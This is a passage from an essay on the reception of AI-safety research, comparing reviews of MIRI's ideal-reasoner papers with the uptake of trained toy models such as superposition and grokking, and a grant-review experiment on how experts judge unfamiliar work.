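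The reviewers mostly found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive." Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisors largely agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, well below the $1.5 million a year it had considered, but it later recommended $3.75 million over three years (Open Philanthropy, 2017).

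Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) gives the reasons in detail, and they fall into roughly four kinds.

| Kind of reason | Examples from the reviews |
|---|---|
| Relevance to real systems | The guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited time; one set-up is "far too general and too unrealistic"; future agents will be "heuristic reasoners" |
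| Method and taste | The researchers have "no real computer science sensibilities"; one result "doesn't feel to my aesthetic" like a deep one |
| Technical quality | The proof of a central lemma has errors; a competent student could derive one paper's main results in "a day or two" |
| Presentation | One paper leaves its motivation unclear and over-complicates its set-up |

The most developed objections were about relevance. One advisor pointed out that a system could meet the standard in the paper on mathematical facts and still be certain of something it had not proved, as long as it would correct itself given more time. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a system that thinks for a limited time and then acts. A reviewer of the paper on slow computations found it almost self-defeating to assume unlimited computing power when the question arises only because computing power is limited.

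These reasons are evidential, but only some are about training. The usual complaint was that no real system would resemble the ideal, however anyone built it. One advisor came closer to the evidential view, expecting that developers would have to train systems to reason well and then test whether they were reliable.

Taste and evidence are hard to separate in some of the reviews. One advisor's example of good research concerned Q-learning, which tends to overestimate future reward. Researchers identified this fault, corrected it with a variant called double Q-learning, and showed that the correction improves deep reinforcement learning. That work is better evidence about trained systems than a theorem about unlimited time, but it is also the kind of work that machine learning researchers do every day.

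The logic paper got a much warmer reception. Its outside reviewer called it exceptionally well written and guessed that about 20 people in the world had the background to begin such a project. The paper came with a working prototype, and one advisor said that many people won't take an idea seriously without an implementation. This supports the familiarity view, although the prototype involved no training. Another advisor thought the paper looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but still rated it less promising than usual for AI safety because they expected future systems to reason by rules of thumb. An unfamiliar style can't easily explain that low rating, since the advisor admired the work.

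MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress, because they wouldn't have time for enough discussion. Its staff later added that the funder had left out the one paper they had written for academic readers, which UAI, an established AI conference, accepted. Much of MIRI's other work was published less formally. For instance, *The Value Learning Problem* began as an in-house technical report in January 2015 and appeared at an IJCAI workshop the following year, according to a MIRI publication list.

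### Was the problem MIRI or the method?

Daniel Dewey, who worked on AI risk at the funder, had spent about 100 hours on MIRI's agenda for the review. In 2017 he explained his own doubts and gave about a 10% chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned AI, given the other research they could do instead.

Dewey's main reason was that he had found no case where a complete definition of ideal reasoning had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a working AI system. He cited AIXI and Solomonoff induction as leading examples of definitions that hadn't. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he thought this was much weaker support than MIRI's argument needed. Research on belief states, which began to appear seven years later, has come close to supplying such a case, because experimenters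 used an ideal predictor to work out what shape to look for in trained transformers.

He also took it as evidence against the approach that few AI researchers were enthusiastic about it. He accepted that some of the lack of interest was social, since MIRI was outside academia and wrote in an unusual way. But the reviewers had described the papers accurately and praised one of them, which he wouldn't have expected from people dismissing MIRI out of hand. Prominent researchers had also taken up other topics that MIRI promoted, such as how to keep an AI system open to correction. If MIRI's reputation had been the main problem, researchers should have avoided those topics too.

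However, Dewey did accept the social explanation for philosophers' neglect of MIRI's decision theory, which he thought was very good. A few philosophers who had studied it closely had told him so, and he knew of no similar endorsements of the work on ideal reasoners. That is a fair reason to treat the two cases differently, but it means that a lack of enthusiasts is weak evidence by itself.

Nate Soares of MIRI suggested in reply that AIXI had little influence partly because the field already used its main ingredients, such as penalties for complexity and searches through a tree of possible moves. On this view, combining them added little for people who already knew them.

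In 2022, Steinhardt estimated that the median machine learning researcher had about 0% sympathy for the philosophical approach to AI safety. He reported that people committed to the engineering approach tended to find the philosophical one confused and ungrounded. "Ungrounded" could be a complaint about evidence or about style.

### Uptake before confirmation

Researchers took up superposition and grokking before anyone had found the corresponding mechanisms in large language models. The superposition paper appeared in September 2022, and by December a group at Conjecture had tested sparse autoencoders on synthetic data. In the autumn of 2023, researchers at Anthropic used the method to recover recognizable features from a one-layer transformer. They did not do the same for Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model, until May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues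 (2024) recall that a major concern had been whether the method would scale.

Templeton and colleagues assumed the superposition hypothesis and did not test it directly. They trained autoencoders with up to 34 million units. Many of the units they examined had clear meanings, including one that responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. In the largest autoencoder, though, about 65% of the units were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

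The gap was longer for grokking. By the end of 2024, researchers had reverse-engineered the Clock, found the Pizza, proposed an explanation based on weight decay and reproduced the delayed jump in kernel machines. Kantamneni and Tegmark didn't report a form of the Clock in language models until 2025. So confirmed transfer can't explain the early interest in either toy.

Researchers may have taken up a toy because they had reason to expect its results to transfer to larger networks. This explanation fits superposition better than grokking. Polysemantic neurons in large networks had already hinted at superposition, but there was no comparable observation of a language model that memorized its training data and generalized much later. Much of the follow-up work on grokking also asked why small networks do it. That question is interesting even if large networks never grok, so researchers could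 study the toy without accepting it as a model of anything else.

Researchers have also kept studying grokking despite the disappointing evidence about the jump. Xu, Gu, Tian and Ootani all published work on it in 2026, most of them with colleagues. This suggests that transfer was never the only reason to study it. But a handful of papers isn't enough to show whether interest would have been greater if the jump had transferred.

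### Other reasons to take up a toy

Experiments on small networks are easy to rerun. The superposition work came with code, and Ootani could train hundreds of networks because each was tiny. But the power-seeking example with four end states needs only a pencil, so ease can't be the whole explanation. Rerunning a network experiment with a change can also give a different answer, so each change is a small project whose result nobody knows beforehand. Zhong and colleagues held the attention fixed and got the Pizza instead of the Clock, and when Tian and colleagues changed how they divided the addition table, the network stopped generalizing.

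Ideal reasoners offer fewer projects of this kind. The reviewer who counted 20 qualified people for the logic paper thought universities worldwide could train only a few more each year. One reviewer of the paper on slow computations thought it was easy to reproduce but unlikely to lead to significant further work.

The explanations based on surprise and on easy follow-up projects are hard to separate from the evidential view, because surprises and follow-up projects both arise when researchers leave part of the outcome to training. Guess and Check helps separate them a little, because it produced a surprising result by drawing weights at random, without gradient descent. Peleg and Hein, Alexander and colleagues, and Madhow and Wang all followed it up, so a toy doesn't need training continuity to attract other researchers. But Guess and Check involved ordinary neural networks, so the familiarity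 view could also explain its appeal.

Superposition also led to a practical tool, the sparse autoencoder. In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) trace its development from a hypothesis, through a test in a toy network, to a method for analysing large models, and recommend this path to others. Elhage and colleagues had proposed such a tool in the original paper, so the prospect of one could have attracted people from the start. Grokking, however, became popular without producing anything as widely used.

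The laboratories' reputations probably helped the papers on trained toy networks. Anthropic published the superposition paper and researchers at OpenAI wrote the first grokking paper, so readers may have trusted the work without waiting for formal review. But Turner was a doctoral student when NeurIPS published the power-seeking theorems, and one of DeepMind's founders admired AIXI.

Another possibility is that researchers preferred toys that had nothing to do with catastrophe. Open Philanthropy believed that MIRI's way of writing about AI risk had made some mainstream researchers dismissive and others reluctant to work on the subject in case people associated them with MIRI. This may well have kept people away from MIRI's papers, but it is a less convincing explanation of the reviews. One advisor complained that the paper on mathematical facts didn't even suggest a connection with safety,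 and the off-switch game and the power-seeking theorems both passed review even though they are openly about losing control of AI.

### An experiment on unfamiliar work

The familiarity view assumes that experts favour work close to their own. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, tested something similar in a real grant competition at an American medical school. They randomly assigned each of 142 evaluators 15 of the 150 short research proposals, and the evaluators scored each one's likely impact from 1 to 10. Evaluators didn't know who had written the proposals or who else was scoring them.

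Boudreau and colleagues measured how far a proposal was from an evaluator's expertise by comparing the subject keywords of the proposal with those of the evaluator's publications. They measured novelty by counting pairs of keywords that had never appeared together in the medical literature.

| Comparison | Difference in score |
|---|---|
| Evaluators who had never published on the disease, compared with those who had | +0.37 |
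| Proposals furthest from the evaluator's expertise, compared with the closest | +0.86 |
| Most novel proposals compared with the least novel, after adjusting for other differences | −2.67 |
| The same comparison without adjustments | −0.25 |

Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own work. They assigned the proposals at random, so they could treat this effect as causal. They suggest that experts notice more of a proposal's faults.

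The penalty for novelty fits the familiarity view better, but the evidence for it is weaker. Researchers can't randomly vary a proposal's novelty while keeping everything else about it the same. The estimate uses only 689 of the 2,130 scores, and without the adjustments the difference is too small to distinguish from zero. The penalty also fell mainly on the most novel fifth of proposals, while among the less novel ones a little more novelty raised the score. The researchers couldn't rule out that the most novel proposals were in fact less promising.

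An ideal reasoner is far from most machine learning researchers' expertise and often new to the literature. In this experiment, distance and novelty had opposite effects. The evaluators were also all medical researchers judging proposals about one group of diseases, so none of them had to compare a theorem with a training run. The MIRI reviews don't show a consistent effect of expertise either. A reviewer who knew the delayed feedback literature in detail found the errors in the paper on slow computations, but the reviewer who knew proof software well gave the logic paper the most favorable review of all.
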